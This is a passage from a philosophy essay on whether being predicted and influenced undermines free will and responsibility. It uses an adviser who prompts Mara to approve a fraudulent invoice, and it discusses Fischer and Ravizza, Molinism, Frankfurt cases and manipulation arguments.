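One approval doesn't show whether Mara was able to respond to reasons against it. To find that out with Fischer and Ravizza's test, we have to change the reasons while keeping the way she decides the same.

Suppose the adviser considers two other messages. One offers Mara a bonus for approving the invoice. The other says, truthfully, that bailiffs are at the merchant's door and he has four minutes to find the money. This makes her panic. Suppose each message also says that a colleague will lose his pension if the firm pays. The figures here are invented.

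| | Bonus message | Panic message |
|---|---|---|
| Approval with the message | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Approval without any message | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Effect of the message | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Approval with the message and the pension news | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Fall due to the pension news | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The adviser can predict Mara's response equally well in both cases, and his message has the same effect. But she has far more control over her decision when he offers the bonus, because she weighs the money against other things, and a strong enough consideration usually outweighs it. The news about her colleague's pension, which is one of Mill's antidotes, counteracts the bonus but hardly registers with her when she is panicking.

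Mara is therefore more in control when someone is effectively bribing her than when she is panicking about a friend. That seems right to me, since we would ordinarily blame her more for selling her approval.

In its original form, which Whiteley (1992) criticises, the test is pass or fail and requires only a "weakly reasons-responsive" mechanism. Even the panicking Mara might have one. She refuses 2 times in 100 when she hears about the pension, and if she refused even once because she took in what her colleague would lose, her panic passes the test. The size of the fall is a better guide than a bare pass to how much control she had, though it isn't part of their theory.

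The figures are informative only if the news about the pension doesn't change how Mara decides. If the news shocked her out of her panic, and she then thought calmly and refused, her refusal would show only that she responds to reasons when calm, which nobody doubted. The added reason also has to be a good one. Wolf's swimmer would still jump in if a bystander offered her money to stay on the beach, but ignoring that offer doesn't mean her control is defective.

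The adviser's actual message, about the merchant's unpaid staff, could resemble either case. If news of the pension would have lowered the probability of Mara's approval to 0.10, her sympathy was one consideration among others. If the probability would have stayed at 0.98, the message influenced her in much the same way as the panic did.

### When someone else picks the reasons

A critic can accept all this and still point out that the adviser chose which reasons Mara weighed, even if she weighed them well. This objection does concern prediction, because he used his forecast to choose those reasons.

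Hume considers a similar objection about God. A man who lights a fuse is answerable for the explosion however long the fuse is, so if God began a chain of causes that leads necessarily to every human crime, God seems answerable for the crimes and people do not. Hume replies that we naturally blame people when we see certain characters and actions, and that remote speculation doesn't change this. A man robbed of a large sum is no less angry because a philosopher thinks that everything is for the best. Hume leaves it a mystery how God could then avoid being the author of sin. The adviser's case raises no such mystery, because he and Mara can both be to blame.

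As for her freedom, everyone's reasons come from somewhere. If Mara had overheard two drivers talking about the merchant's unpaid staff, she would have had the same reason to help him and might have weighed it the same way. The adviser's choice of that reason doesn't by itself make her worse at weighing it.

What he leaves out can matter more. Suppose he offers the bonus but doesn't mention the pension, because he predicts that the news would cut his chances from 99% to 10%. Mara passes the test, since she would probably have refused if she had known. But her responsiveness to reasons didn't help her, because he kept the decisive reason from her. So the test can show that her capacity was intact without showing that she had a fair chance to use it. The forecast made him better at choosing what to hide, but her complaint would be that he hid something, and she could make the same complaint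 if he had acted on a vague hunch.

### The Consequence Argument

Another objection is that if determinism is true, Mara could not have done otherwise, however well she responds to reasons. Peter van Inwagen called the best-known argument for this the Consequence Argument. It applies to Mara as follows.

1. If determinism is true, her approval is a consequence of the remote past and the laws of nature.
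2. The remote past is not up to her.
3. The laws of nature are not up to her.
4. So if determinism is true, her approval is not up to her.

The argument relies on Rule Beta. Roughly, this is the principle that if nobody has any choice about one fact, and nobody has any choice about whether that fact leads to another, then nobody has any choice about the second fact. To conclude from this lack of choice that an action is unfree, incompatibilists add the premise that a person acted freely only if she could have done otherwise, as Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) put it.

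Fischer and Ravizza can deny the added premise, because Joe is to blame for pushing the child even though he could not have avoided it. Wolf can't make the same reply about wrong acts. As Fischer and Ravizza point out, if determinism is true and the Consequence Argument is sound, her view implies that nobody is to blame for doing anything bad.

List keeps the premise and disputes what "could have done otherwise" means. Suppose that 100 different states of Mara's brain all amount to the same state of mind, in which she has read the message, knows that the timber never came and wants to help her friend. If determinism is true, each brain state leads to exactly one decision. But if 99 of them lead to approval and one to refusal, her state of mind leaves both decisions possible even though her brain state doesn't. List argues that free will depends on what a person's state of mind leaves possible,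 because we explain what people do by their beliefs, their aims and the options they choose between. An incompatibilist will answer that Mara is always in one particular brain state, and that it wasn't up to her which.

Whoever is right, this dispute is about determinism, not the adviser. The Consequence Argument would also apply if Mara had found the invoice herself and approved it on a whim nobody could have foreseen. It would apply to the adviser's decision to write to her, too. So it can't show that induced or predictable choices are especially unfree.

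Rule Beta does raise one problem more closely related to predictability. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *When the Will is Free*, note that determinism may not be the only worry for incompatibilists who also believe that most of us are usually free to do otherwise. Van Inwagen had argued that, given principles like Beta, we are seldom free to do otherwise even if determinism is false, because we usually see clearly what to do and have no reason to do anything else. Such choices are also the easiest to predict. But if van Inwagen is right about them, we have no alternative because we lack any reason to do otherwise, whether or not anyone predicts what we will do.

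### Where the character came from

Kane objects that responding to reasons isn't enough for freedom if a person's whole life is determined. As in Luther's case, some of the choices that formed the person's character must have been undetermined. Imagine two women in Mara's position, each of whom would take the bonus 99 times in 100, but only 10 times in 100 after hearing the pension news. One became the person she is through struggles that could have gone either way, while upbringing and circumstances completely fixed the other's character. Fischer and Ravizza's test gives the same result for both, but Kane would say that only the first can be free. Since the adviser can predict both women equally well, this objection is also about determinism, here in how a person's character was formed.

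Mill answered a version of this objection from the followers of the social reformer Robert Owen, who held that a person's character is formed for him and not by him. Mill replied that a person's own wish to change helps form his character. He agreed with the Owenites that this wish also comes from circumstances, and suggested that it usually comes from experience, such as the painful results of the person's earlier character. But he insisted that having no power to change is very different from having a power that one will use only if one wants to. Kane could not accept this as enough, because if determinism is true, circumstances that Mara never chose would settle both whether she wants to change and whether she succeeds.

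Compatibilists can reply that Kane's undetermined choices would be a matter of luck. Hume held that liberty, if it means the absence of necessity, is the same thing as chance. According to Ware, Leonhard Creuzer made a related complaint against Kant in 1793: if the will can choose either a good or an evil character, nothing explains why it chooses one and not the other. Kane answers that in a self-forming struggle the person has her own reasons for each option and is trying to act on both, so whichever she chooses, she chooses it for her own reasons. His critics reply that this still doesn't explain why she acted on one set of reasons rather than the other.

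On Mill's view, Mara's history can affect how free she is whether or not her past choices were undetermined. He says that if we have tried to change our character and failed, then to that extent "we are not free". Suppose Mara has spent years trying to stop giving in to friends who need money, and gives in again when she reads the adviser's message. Mill's view implies that she is less free than a woman who has never wanted to be any different, even if the adviser would have been 99% sure how each would respond.

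## Why certain prediction and determinism are different things

Prediction and determinism are easy to confuse because the best-known description of a determined world includes a predictor. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and that can do all the calculations. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intellect, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past.

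Laplace's intellect has complete information about one moment and the capacity to work out what follows from it, but determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone has either. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix whether Mara will approve the invoice, but it doesn't follow that anyone could find out beforehand.

### Determinism without a predictor

*Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, by Deery and Nahmias, argues that nobody in a universe with our laws of nature could have the information that Laplace's intellect has, because nothing, including information, travels faster than light. Suppose you set up 5,000 dominoes so that the last one will fall in exactly 500 seconds, hit a switch and light up a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. You push the first domino, and all the others fall on time, but the sign stays dark. Just as you pushed, a flare left the sun, and its radiation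 reached the earth 500 seconds later and disabled the switch. Every step could be determined by earlier events and the laws of nature. But you couldn't have known about the flare when you pushed the domino, because no news of it could have reached you before the radiation did.

The general version uses an event's backward light cone, which contains everything earlier that could have influenced the event, given that no influence outruns light. Someone predicting an event now has information only from her own backward light cone, which includes nothing happening elsewhere at this moment. Some of those things could still affect the event. If the event is a decision Mara will make at her desk this time tomorrow, it could be affected by anything happening now within about 26 billion kilometres of the desk, more than five times the distance to Neptune. The predictor also can't fill the gap by calculating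 forward from older information. To work out what the sun is doing now from how it looked eight minutes ago, she would need to know everything that has reached the sun in the meantime, including things she can't yet have any information about.

Deery and Nahmias call this the light-cone limit. They also follow the philosopher Jenann Ismael in holding that the distant events do not yet exist for the predictor, and are not merely unknown to her. Their case against certain prediction doesn't seem to need this claim, since missing information is enough to make a forecast less than certain.

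The limit rules out certainty but still allows the adviser to be 99% reliable. Deery and Nahmias grant that the earth is isolated enough for some short-range forecasts to come true. The limit matters more over long periods. In one of their examples, a man would have stolen a wallet he found in the street, but a message from aliens thirty light-years away arrives that day and he stays at home to watch the news. Nobody on earth could have known about the message when the aliens sent it thirty years earlier.

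Deery and Nahmias chose thirty years because they are criticizing the manipulation argument for incompatibilism, which relies on long-range prediction. In a version they adapt from Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists program a man at the start of his life so that, decades later, he is determined to steal the wallet. In Alfred Mele's version, a goddess called Diana does the same by designing the zygote he grows from. The man deliberates as well as anyone. Defenders of the argument expect us to judge that he isn't free, and then argue that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary thief in a determined world. But his designers can ensure the theft only if they know what each possible design would lead to decades later. In our universe they couldn't know this even if determinism were true. Deery and Nahmias conclude that the argument shows, at most, that people are unfree in determined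 worlds where such prediction is possible.

An obvious objection is that a limit of physics is irrelevant to a thought experiment. Diana is imaginary, so if the speed of light limits her, we can put her outside the universe. The example is only meant to illustrate that in a determined world our actions result from causes beyond our control, which would be true whatever the speed of light.

Deery and Nahmias answer that the case adds to determinism a being outside nature who knows everything and can intervene. If we judge the man unfree because of her, the threat to his freedom may come from her and not from determinism. They also doubt that we can trust our judgements about such a case. We learned what manipulation is from real manipulators, who bypass people's reasoning or watch them and adjust, and no one has met a manipulator who fixed someone's theft thirty years in advance. Pereboom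 thinks the man would still seem unfree if a random force field had altered him instead. Deery and Nahmias reply that the force field is just another cause, like those in anyone's past, and that people are much less likely to judge him unfree when no one is controlling the outcome.

This won't persuade incompatibilists who rely on the Consequence Argument, but they never thought the threat from determinism depended on prediction. Other people may feel less uneasy about the programmed man once his designers can't foresee what he will do. If so, they were troubled that he was carrying out someone else's plan, which could happen in a world without determinism.

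### Prediction without determinism

Reliable prediction doesn't require determinism. If Mara's approval were undetermined but had a 99% chance of happening, a forecaster who knew the chance would be right 99 times in 100. Certainty about an undetermined choice is harder to explain, and the most developed account of how it might be possible comes from theology.

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, believed that free acts are undetermined and that God plans everything that happens. To reconcile these beliefs, he credited God with middle knowledge, the knowledge of what each person would freely do in every possible situation. Fischer's *More on Molinism* describes three "moments" in God's knowledge, which follow one another in logic but not necessarily in time. The account below adds God's decision to these moments.

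1. God knows all necessary truths, including everything that each possible person *could* do.
2. God knows what each possible person *would* freely do in each possible situation. This is the middle knowledge.
3. God decides whom to create and which situations to put them in.
4. God therefore knows everything that will happen, including every free act.

Suppose God wants Mara to approve the invoice. He knows she would freely approve it if she read the message about the merchant's staff, and would freely refuse if she read a different one. So he makes sure she reads the first message, and she approves. He gets the act he wanted without determining it. She could still have refused, even in the categorical sense that libertarians require.

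Philosophers call the truths God knows at step 2 counterfactuals of freedom. *An Anti-Molinist Argument* (Adams 1991) explains that they can't be necessary truths, because then the situation would necessitate the act and it wouldn't be free. God can't make them true either, because then he would be causing the act. He has to work with whichever ones happen to be true, so he can't get an act from someone who wouldn't freely do it in any situation. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, thought God could still get almost any free act he wanted, and found the alternative incredible. The contemporary philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued that God might not be able to get the very best patterns of free action.

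Even with this limit, middle knowledge would give whoever had it enormous power. Adams remarks that with it "you would probably not need omnipotence to establish yourself as emperor of the world". Knowing only the future would be much less useful, because God wouldn't learn from it what difference each message would make. With middle knowledge, God would know whether he was dealing with the willing Mara or the reluctant one, which the adviser may not know.

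Molina's account is therefore the purest test of whether being predicted can make a person unfree. The forecast is certain, the influencer uses it to arrange the circumstances, and nothing determines the act. Anyone who thinks Mara is unfree in this story can't attribute that to determinism. If she is free, then certain prediction and deliberate arrangement don't remove freedom even together, and it is hard to see how the adviser's less certain forecast and single message could. You don't have to believe in God to use the test, just as you don't have to believe in Diana to consider Mele's argument, but it does matter whether middle knowledge is coherent.

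### Power to do otherwise

William Hasker argues that the people in Molina's account are not free because they have no power to do otherwise. Adams sets out the argument, outlined below, with Hasker's example of Elizabeth, who accepts a research grant.

1. On Molina's view, it is true that Elizabeth would accept the grant if someone offered it to her in these circumstances, and she does not bring about truths of this kind about herself.
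2. If she refused the grant in these circumstances, it would have to be true instead that she would refuse it if offered.
3. If you have the power to bring something about, you also have the power to bring about anything it entails that isn't already the case.
4. So Elizabeth has the power to refuse only if she has the power to make it true that she would refuse if offered.
5. She has no such power, so she can't refuse, and she doesn't accept freely.

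Adams is inclined to think that an argument along these lines is sound, but he sees places where a critic could resist. For example, people may have the power to bring about these truths even though they don't bring them about. He therefore offers a version based on the order of explanation. God took into account the truth that Elizabeth would accept when he decided to create her, so that truth comes before his decision in this order. His decision comes before her existence, which comes before her choice, so the truth comes before her choice too. But Adams holds that an act is free only if nothing that comes before the person's choice in this order rules out her doing otherwise. The truth that Elizabeth would accept rules out her refusing, so she doesn't accept freely. He admits that this requirement is the most debatable premise left and expects Molina's followers to attack it.

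Their main reply, which *Modest Molinism* (Bergmann 2024) takes from Thomas Flint, is that Elizabeth has power over which of these truths hold, though God does not. She was able to refuse the grant, and if she had refused, it would have been false that she would accept it. Adams would ask how her choice could help to explain a truth that came before God's decision to create her. To answer, anyone who gives Flint's reply seems to need either a circular explanation or a different account of what comes before what.

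But even if Hasker and Adams are right about Elizabeth, their arguments don't apply to the adviser's forecast. On their account, a truth about Elizabeth's choice threatens her freedom because it was in place before she existed and didn't depend on her. The adviser bases the forecast on years of watching what Mara does, so her character and past choices explain it. The forecast could also be wrong, so it doesn't rule out her refusing.

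Adams also has a more basic doubt about middle knowledge, because he thinks counterfactuals of freedom are in general false. If the circumstances don't necessitate Elizabeth's acceptance, he can't see what would make it true that she *would* accept in them, particularly if nobody ever offers her the grant. If he is right, there are no such truths for God to know, and nobody could be certain of an undetermined choice in the way Molina supposed. This objection doesn't affect an adviser who only wants to know what Mara would *probably* do.

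### The charge of manipulation

Other critics, including Hasker, have raised an objection closer to Mara's case. They say that a God who puts people in situations where he knows they will do as he wishes is manipulating them, and that they are therefore not free. Dean Zimmerman strengthened the objection in two ways, which Bergmann separates.

Zimmerman adds that if nothing about a situation has to explain what a person would do in it, her choice might depend on something that seems completely irrelevant. His favourite example is the arrangement of specks of dust before the Big Bang. God might get her to do one thing by arranging the dust one way and another thing by arranging it differently. Bergmann replies that a follower of Molina can deny this by holding that God gets people to act freely only through things that affect their mental states. The restriction seems sensible, since someone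 whose choices varied with ancient dust would hardly be responding to reasons. It also makes God's method more like that of the adviser, who gives Mara something to think about.

In the other addition, which Bergmann calls the extreme manipulation objection, Zimmerman argues that Molina's followers must allow for a possible world in which God could get every possible free creature to do anything it could possibly do. He finds it incredible that anyone would be free under those conditions, and he is tempted to say that being free simply means, among other things, not being under someone else's complete control. He admits he doesn't see how to prove this. He tells stories to make it persuasive, but Flint and Bergmann think the stories wouldn't sway anyone who was undecided.

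Bergmann adds four points. The first depends on his modest version of Molina's view, which leaves open whether the world Zimmerman describes is possible. Bergmann concedes that this point may not achieve much, because Zimmerman could reformulate the objection to avoid it.

His second point is that extreme manipulation is no worse for freedom than the ordinary kind. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus sends his disciples to fetch a donkey and tells them to tell its owner, "The Lord has need of it." Jesus seems to know that the owner will freely give up the donkey when he hears this. Zimmerman accepts that if the owner is free, then so is the person whose every possible action is under God's control. He hopes his readers will conclude that neither is free. Bergmann is inclined to think the owner is free, and so concludes that both are.

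Third, Bergmann says the word "manipulation" suggests bad motives and a lack of respect, neither of which applies to a perfectly good God. Finally, he points out that Zimmerman is an open theist, someone who thinks God lacks complete foreknowledge of free acts. Even the God of open theism knows people's motives and weaknesses extremely well, and could influence them far more skilfully than parents influence their children or con artists their victims. Bergmann thinks a loving God would use that ability for our good. If open theists agree, they can't say that God's goodness would prevent him from controlling us in the way Molina describes.

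These last two points are about whether God would be *wronging* people, and they don't help much in deciding whether those people are free. An influencer who means well can have just as much control over someone as one who means harm, and the comparison with con artists is not reassuring. The argument therefore depends mostly on the donkey's owner. His case is much like Mara's without the fraud, since someone knows which sentence will get him to act and arranges for him to hear it. It would be strange to say that he gave up his donkey unfreely just because Jesus knew that he would.

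Someone who shares Zimmerman's intuition could reject Zimmerman's concession and insist that being able to get any act from anyone is importantly different from getting one act with one sentence. It is certainly much more control. But God uses only one of his options at a time. If the owner would be free when God has only one sentence he could say, it isn't clear why the owner would be unfree when God has a thousand others that he never uses.

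### Frankfurt's standby controller

Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues against the principle that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. In its example, which also involves unused power, Black would have made Jones do what Black wants, but never has to because Jones does it on his own.

He leads up to the example with a case about a threat. Suppose Jones has decided to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones is so terrified that he forgets his decision and acts only from fear, we excuse him. But suppose he acts only on his earlier decision, even though the threat would have been enough to make him do it. Frankfurt thinks Jones is then fully responsible, because the threat had nothing to do with why he acted. In the same way, Black's presence may make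 an act unavoidable without helping to bring it about.

Black has to know when to step in. Frankfurt calls him "an excellent judge of such things" and suggests in a footnote how Black might tell what Jones is about to decide. Perhaps Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. Frankfurt adds that this doesn't assume determinism, because nothing earlier need have determined whether Jones's face would twitch.

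Kane and Widerker (1995), in *Libertarian Freedom and the Avoidability of Decisions*, based the best-known objection to the example on this sign. Cain (2014) reports general agreement that it is the most pressing difficulty for such examples. Suppose Jones's face twitches when he is about to decide to spare Smith, and Black will take over if he sees a twitch. Jones's face does not twitch, and he decides to shoot. Was the absence of a twitch enough, given the laws of nature, to ensure that he would decide to shoot?

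- If it was, then something that happened before the decision determined it. Libertarians deny that people are responsible for such decisions, unless they are responsible for what determined them. So they have no reason to accept that Jones is to blame, and the example assumes what it was supposed to prove.
- If it wasn't, then Jones could have decided to spare Smith without twitching first. Black would have missed his chance, so Jones had an alternative after all.

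Even if the twitch has been a correct sign of what Jones will do a thousand times out of a thousand, Jones can still surprise Black unless something guarantees that it will be correct again. By the same reasoning, a libertarian can say that Mara can still refuse despite the adviser's excellent record.

Fischer (1995), in *Libertarianism And Avoidability*, replies that on Molina's view the sign could be perfectly reliable without determinism. Perhaps it is simply true that Jones would decide to shoot if his face didn't twitch, although the lack of a twitch doesn't cause him to. Widerker had already considered this suggestion and thought that it leaves Jones able to decide otherwise. If somebody knows that you will freely tell him the time if he asks, his asking doesn't take away your power to keep quiet.

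Fischer thinks the two cases differ, partly because nobody is waiting to force the time out of you. He also argues that if the link between sign and decision never fails, Jones could spare Smith only if his own face had twitched a moment ago. It didn't, and Jones can't change the past. Widerker and Katzoff, in *Avoidability and Libertarianism*, answer that this reply is unconvincing and undermines Molina's own view. The people Molina describes are supposed to be able to refuse even though a truth links their situation to what they do. If Fischer's reasoning about the past works for Jones, it may also apply to them.

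Fischer has another reply, which doesn't depend on Molina. He borrows from Dennett the idea that chance might play a part earlier, while a person is still deliberating. Which considerations occur to Jones, and in what order, could be undetermined, but once he has judged which option is best, his decision follows inevitably. Black can then use the judgement as his sign of what Jones will decide. Fischer allows that people sometimes could have judged differently, but he doubts that their responsibility depends on it. If you pull a drowning baby out of a swimming pool, you could perhaps have judged it best to leave the baby there, but that is hardly why you deserve praise.

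In later work, Fischer also responded to the other side of the objection. Cohen writes in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument* that Fischer accepted that Jones's decision might be determined, and tried to show that if determinism does rule out responsibility, it doesn't do so by taking away alternatives.

Hunt's *Black the Libertarian* gives an example that doesn't need a reliable forecast. Smith humiliates Jones with a practical joke, and it occurs to Jones to kill him. Jones could decide against the killing only if he first considered sparing Smith. Nothing prevents him from considering it, but he never does, and he shoots Smith. Black has installed a device that would have forced Jones to decide on murder if he had considered sparing Smith. The device doesn't have to predict anything, because it responds to a step that Jones would have to take before he could decide otherwise.

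One objection is that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have considered sparing Smith. Hunt replies that merely considering it would not have made him any less to blame, so this alternative can't be what makes him blameworthy. Philosophers still disagree about such examples (see Paskell 2025, *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives*). If Hunt is right, a person can be to blame for a decision he couldn't have avoided. But we learn little about prediction from the example, because Black has stopped predicting.

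### Does an unused forecast take anything away?

In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin denies that Black's forecasts, however good, deprive Jones of anything. In her example, you and she bet on a coin toss every evening, and she always bets on heads. Her friend Black can somehow foresee each morning how the coin would land that evening. If it would land tails, he rigs it to land heads; otherwise he does nothing. One evening you lose on a coin that he didn't rig. Did she cheat you?

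Vihvelin says she didn't. Black was prepared to cheat, but he had no effect on this toss, and the chance of tails was one half. You would be foolish to go on playing, because the coin *will* never land tails, but it doesn't follow that it never *can*. It can't land tails on the evenings when Black has rigged it, but it can on the others, when it just happens to land heads. She says the same about Jones. He can't decide otherwise when Black steps in, but when Black foresees that Jones will do what Black wants and leaves him alone, Jones keeps whatever ability he had before.

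Vihvelin argues that a coin Black left alone could have landed tails, even though he would have made it land heads if it had been about to land tails. In her view, concluding that tails was impossible confuses what would have happened if Black had interfered with what could have happened when he didn't. She thinks anyone who moves from "it will always be heads" to "it must be heads" is reasoning like a fatalist.

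Vihvelin's story works only if Black foresees what Jones will do. A controller who stops Jones only after he begins to make an unwanted choice doesn't need a forecast. But that controller has to let Jones begin, so Jones could at least have begun to choose otherwise. Vihvelin argues that neither kind of controller gives us a case where someone is to blame but could not even have begun to choose otherwise. She is a compatibilist, but unlike Frankfurt she thinks responsibility requires alternatives.

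Frankfurt and Vihvelin therefore disagree about whether Jones could have decided otherwise, but they agree that he is as responsible for what he did as he would have been if Black had never existed. Libertarians who think a perfectly reliable sign would have to determine Jones's decision may deny that he is responsible, but they would do so because his decision was determined, not because Black could read the sign. The adviser would be in Black's position if he had foreseen that Mara would approve the invoice without prompting and had not sent his message.

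## When the influencer acts on the forecast

Mara's adviser sent the message because of what he foresaw, and Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, left room for a threat to free will in such cases. A fifteen-year-old had asked the website AskPhilosophers whether a theory that predicted human behaviour would destroy our ideas about free will. Lipton (2005) replied that you could know someone well enough to predict their every move without taking away their free will, so long as you didn't use the knowledge to influence them. His reason was that "You are not interfering." Deery and Nahmias note that Pereboom and Mele, who devised the stories of the programmed man and the designed zygote, agree at least that predicting without intervening does not threaten free will in the way that intervening does.

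Using a forecast doesn't always threaten freedom either. If a friend knows that you hate crowds and books a table somewhere quiet, she has used her knowledge of you to influence where you eat, but you are no less free. The adviser foresaw Mara's approval, wanted it, and did something that got it. How could his use of the forecast have made her less free?

### Diana's zygote

Mele's goddess Diana does all of this on a larger scale. In his original 2006 story, quoted in Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She designs a zygote that will grow into a rational, self-controlled man. He will judge a certain act to be best and do it, and the act will bring about the event. Mele doesn't say what the act is, but in Deery and Nahmias's version it is a theft. The man, Manny, finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's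 ID, considers returning it, and keeps the money.

They compare Manny with Danny, who lives the same life in a determined world and keeps the same money, but whose parents conceived him in the ordinary way. The two men think the same thoughts for thirty years. If Manny is less free than Danny, it must be because someone foresaw the theft, wanted it and designed his zygote to bring it about. The comparison isolates the effect of foresight and intention on freedom, even though the light-cone limit prevents anyone in our universe from doing what Diana does.

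Diana is certain of the result, while the adviser is only 99% sure. Deery and Nahmias think this difference matters a great deal, because a manipulator who can't predict perfectly can't form the kind of intention Diana has. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, reply that people carry out long-term plans, and manipulate one another, without perfect foresight. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, points out that if Diana could only make the act very likely, and it then happened, we would still say she had brought it about. They seem to be right, since we would still blame a poisoner whose dose had a 1% chance of failing.

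### Which cause is the source

In 2017 Deery and Nahmias argued that Manny, unlike Danny, is not the source of his theft. They relied on interventionism, a theory on which one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving its usual causes and the background alone, would change the second. Manny's decision passes this test, since he would have returned the wallet if he had decided to. Diana's decision passes it too. To choose between the two decisions, Deery and Nahmias compared how strongly each is linked to the theft, using two conditions that Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, call reliability and stability.

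- **Reliability.** Keep the background fixed and vary the cause. The more settings of the cause from which you can correctly predict the effect, the more reliable the link. A world-class darts player who aims at the triple twenty hits it, and if she had aimed at the bullseye she would have hit that. For most of us, knowing where we aimed tells you much less about where the dart went.
- **Stability.** Now vary the background. The more such changes the link survives, the more stable it is. With no doctor nearby, a shot in the leg can kill as surely as a shot in the heart. But a passing doctor might save the first victim and probably couldn't save the second, so the shot in the heart has the more stable link to death.

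The source of an event is the cause with the strongest link to it. Deery and Nahmias hold that a person is fully free and responsible only if the source of his act lies in his own psychology, specifically in the capacities that compatibilists normally consider sufficient for freedom. They sometimes say that someone who fails this condition isn't free, and sometimes only that he is less free.

Diana's decision and Manny's are about equally reliable, so stability has to separate them. Suppose that just after Manny decides to keep the money, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks away, so his decision no longer leads to the theft. But Diana would have foreseen the text and designed him a little differently, perhaps so that he turned his phone off that morning. Her decision leads to the theft with or without the text, which makes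 her the source. Nobody arranges Danny's life to prevent distractions. The events that determined his theft thirty years in advance would have led to a different outcome if the background had been slightly different, so his own decision has the strongest link to the theft.

Diana's link is so stable because she wants a result and would change her method to get it. William James illustrated this feature of purposeful action in 1890 by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings move straight towards a magnet, and if you put a card in the way, they press against it. Romeo heads for Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he finds a way over it.

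A forecast gives the adviser this kind of stability only if he also has a plan for when something goes wrong. One adviser might have only the message about the merchant's staff and give up if it fails. Another might telephone if his email doesn't arrive, remind Mara if she forgets, and try other true messages until one works. In the table, both are dealing with the reluctant Mara, who would almost certainly refuse if nobody wrote to her. It shows whether the firm still pays when we change the background but keep the decision at the top of each column fixed.

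| Change in the background | Mara decides to approve | Adviser with one message decides to get approval | Adviser with fallbacks decides to get approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The email goes to her spam folder | Yes | No | Yes |
| She hears that the merchant gambled the wages away | Yes | No | Yes |
| A phone call makes her forget the invoice after she has decided | No | No | Yes |
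| The payment system is down that day | No | No | Yes, a day late |

The adviser with one message can succeed only through Mara's decision. Anything that stops her decision from leading to a payment also stops his message from leading to one, and his message can fail in ways that her decision can't. So Mara is the source of the approval. The adviser with fallbacks gets his payment in some situations where her decision alone would not have produced it, so his link to the payment is more stable than hers. If nothing goes wrong, both advisers send the same email, with the same forecast and the same effect, so you can't tell them apart from the 99% or the effect of 0.97.

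It doesn't quite follow that the second adviser is the source. Mara could also pay half the invoice or hold it for a month, and he may be unable to get her to do either. If so, her decision is the more reliable cause but his is more stable, and we can't tell from the account which matters more.

### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that the two conditions can conflict in this way. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and she poisons the man's dinner on a Thursday evening. Her decision has the more reliable link to the murder, because the murder would have changed if she had chosen another day or weapon, while the boss decided only whether to hire someone and whom. His decision has the more stable link, because she might have carried out his order despite a cold that would have stopped her from killing for fun, and he could have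 hired someone else if she had failed.

If the source of the murder must have both the most reliable and the most stable link to it, then the murder has no source and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible, which can't be right. Deery and Nahmias might say that one kind of strength is enough, so that the boss and the assassin are both sources. But Manny's decision causes the theft as reliably as Diana's does, so he would be a source too, and would no longer differ from Danny in the way Deery and Nahmias need.

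They could also rank the two conditions. If reliability comes first, the boss escapes responsibility because the assassin had more ways of killing the man than he had of hiring her. If stability comes first, the assassin escapes responsibility because the boss was more persistent. Stability can also pick out a cause that can't be blamed. Tierney and Glick imagine a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole. The pothole might have led to a crash in a wider range of conditions than his distraction, but the driver is still to blame.

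The most promising repair is to allow that people can be sources to different degrees. The boss might then be more of a source than the assassin, and both could still be responsible. But Manny's decision is linked to his theft exactly as strongly as Danny's decision is to Danny's theft. Diana may be more of a source than either man, but that doesn't make Manny any less of one, unless we assume there is a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. Torek rejects that assumption because responsibility usually multiplies when several people pursue a goal together.

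A defender could say that the assassin's decision already includes the boss's order, since the order is one of her reasons. Her link would then be at least as stable as the boss's, but she would be the only source, and the boss would again be excused. Tierney and Glick add that if we decide what to include by asking who seems free, we can't then use the result to find out who is free.

I think this objection defeats the use of the strongest link as a test of whether the target is free. The account is still a good guide to how someone could prevent the act. Training Mara to resist appeals on behalf of friends may be enough to prevent the next false invoice if the firm is dealing with the adviser who has one message. Such training would do little against the other adviser, who would try something else, so the firm would have to stop him from reaching her. But a person can act freely, as the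 assassin did, even when the way to prevent the act is to stop someone else.

### Dead, mistaken and lucky manipulators

Deery and Nahmias's account is what De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator-focused view, on which a target is less free or less responsible because they are subject to another person's will. De Marco and Cyr test several of these views on variations of one of Mele's cases. Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of a contented killer. She wakes up surprised to want to kill her neighbour George, finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him. Many people judge that she isn't responsible.

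Gideon Yaffe argues that manipulators limit a person's freedom by tracking how she comes to respond to reasons and correcting her if she departs from their plan, which leaves fewer lives open to her than causes without a purpose would. This might explain why Sally is unfree. But if the psychologists died as soon as they finished the operation, nobody would be watching her, and she would seem no freer than if they had lived.

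Intention is another candidate. Robyn Repko Waller holds that a target deserves less blame for an act if someone else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about. But in one variation, the operation goes slightly wrong and Sally kills Henry, whom nobody wanted dead. In another, the psychologists have the wrong address and operate on Sally by mistake. In both cases, she seems no more responsible than in the original story.

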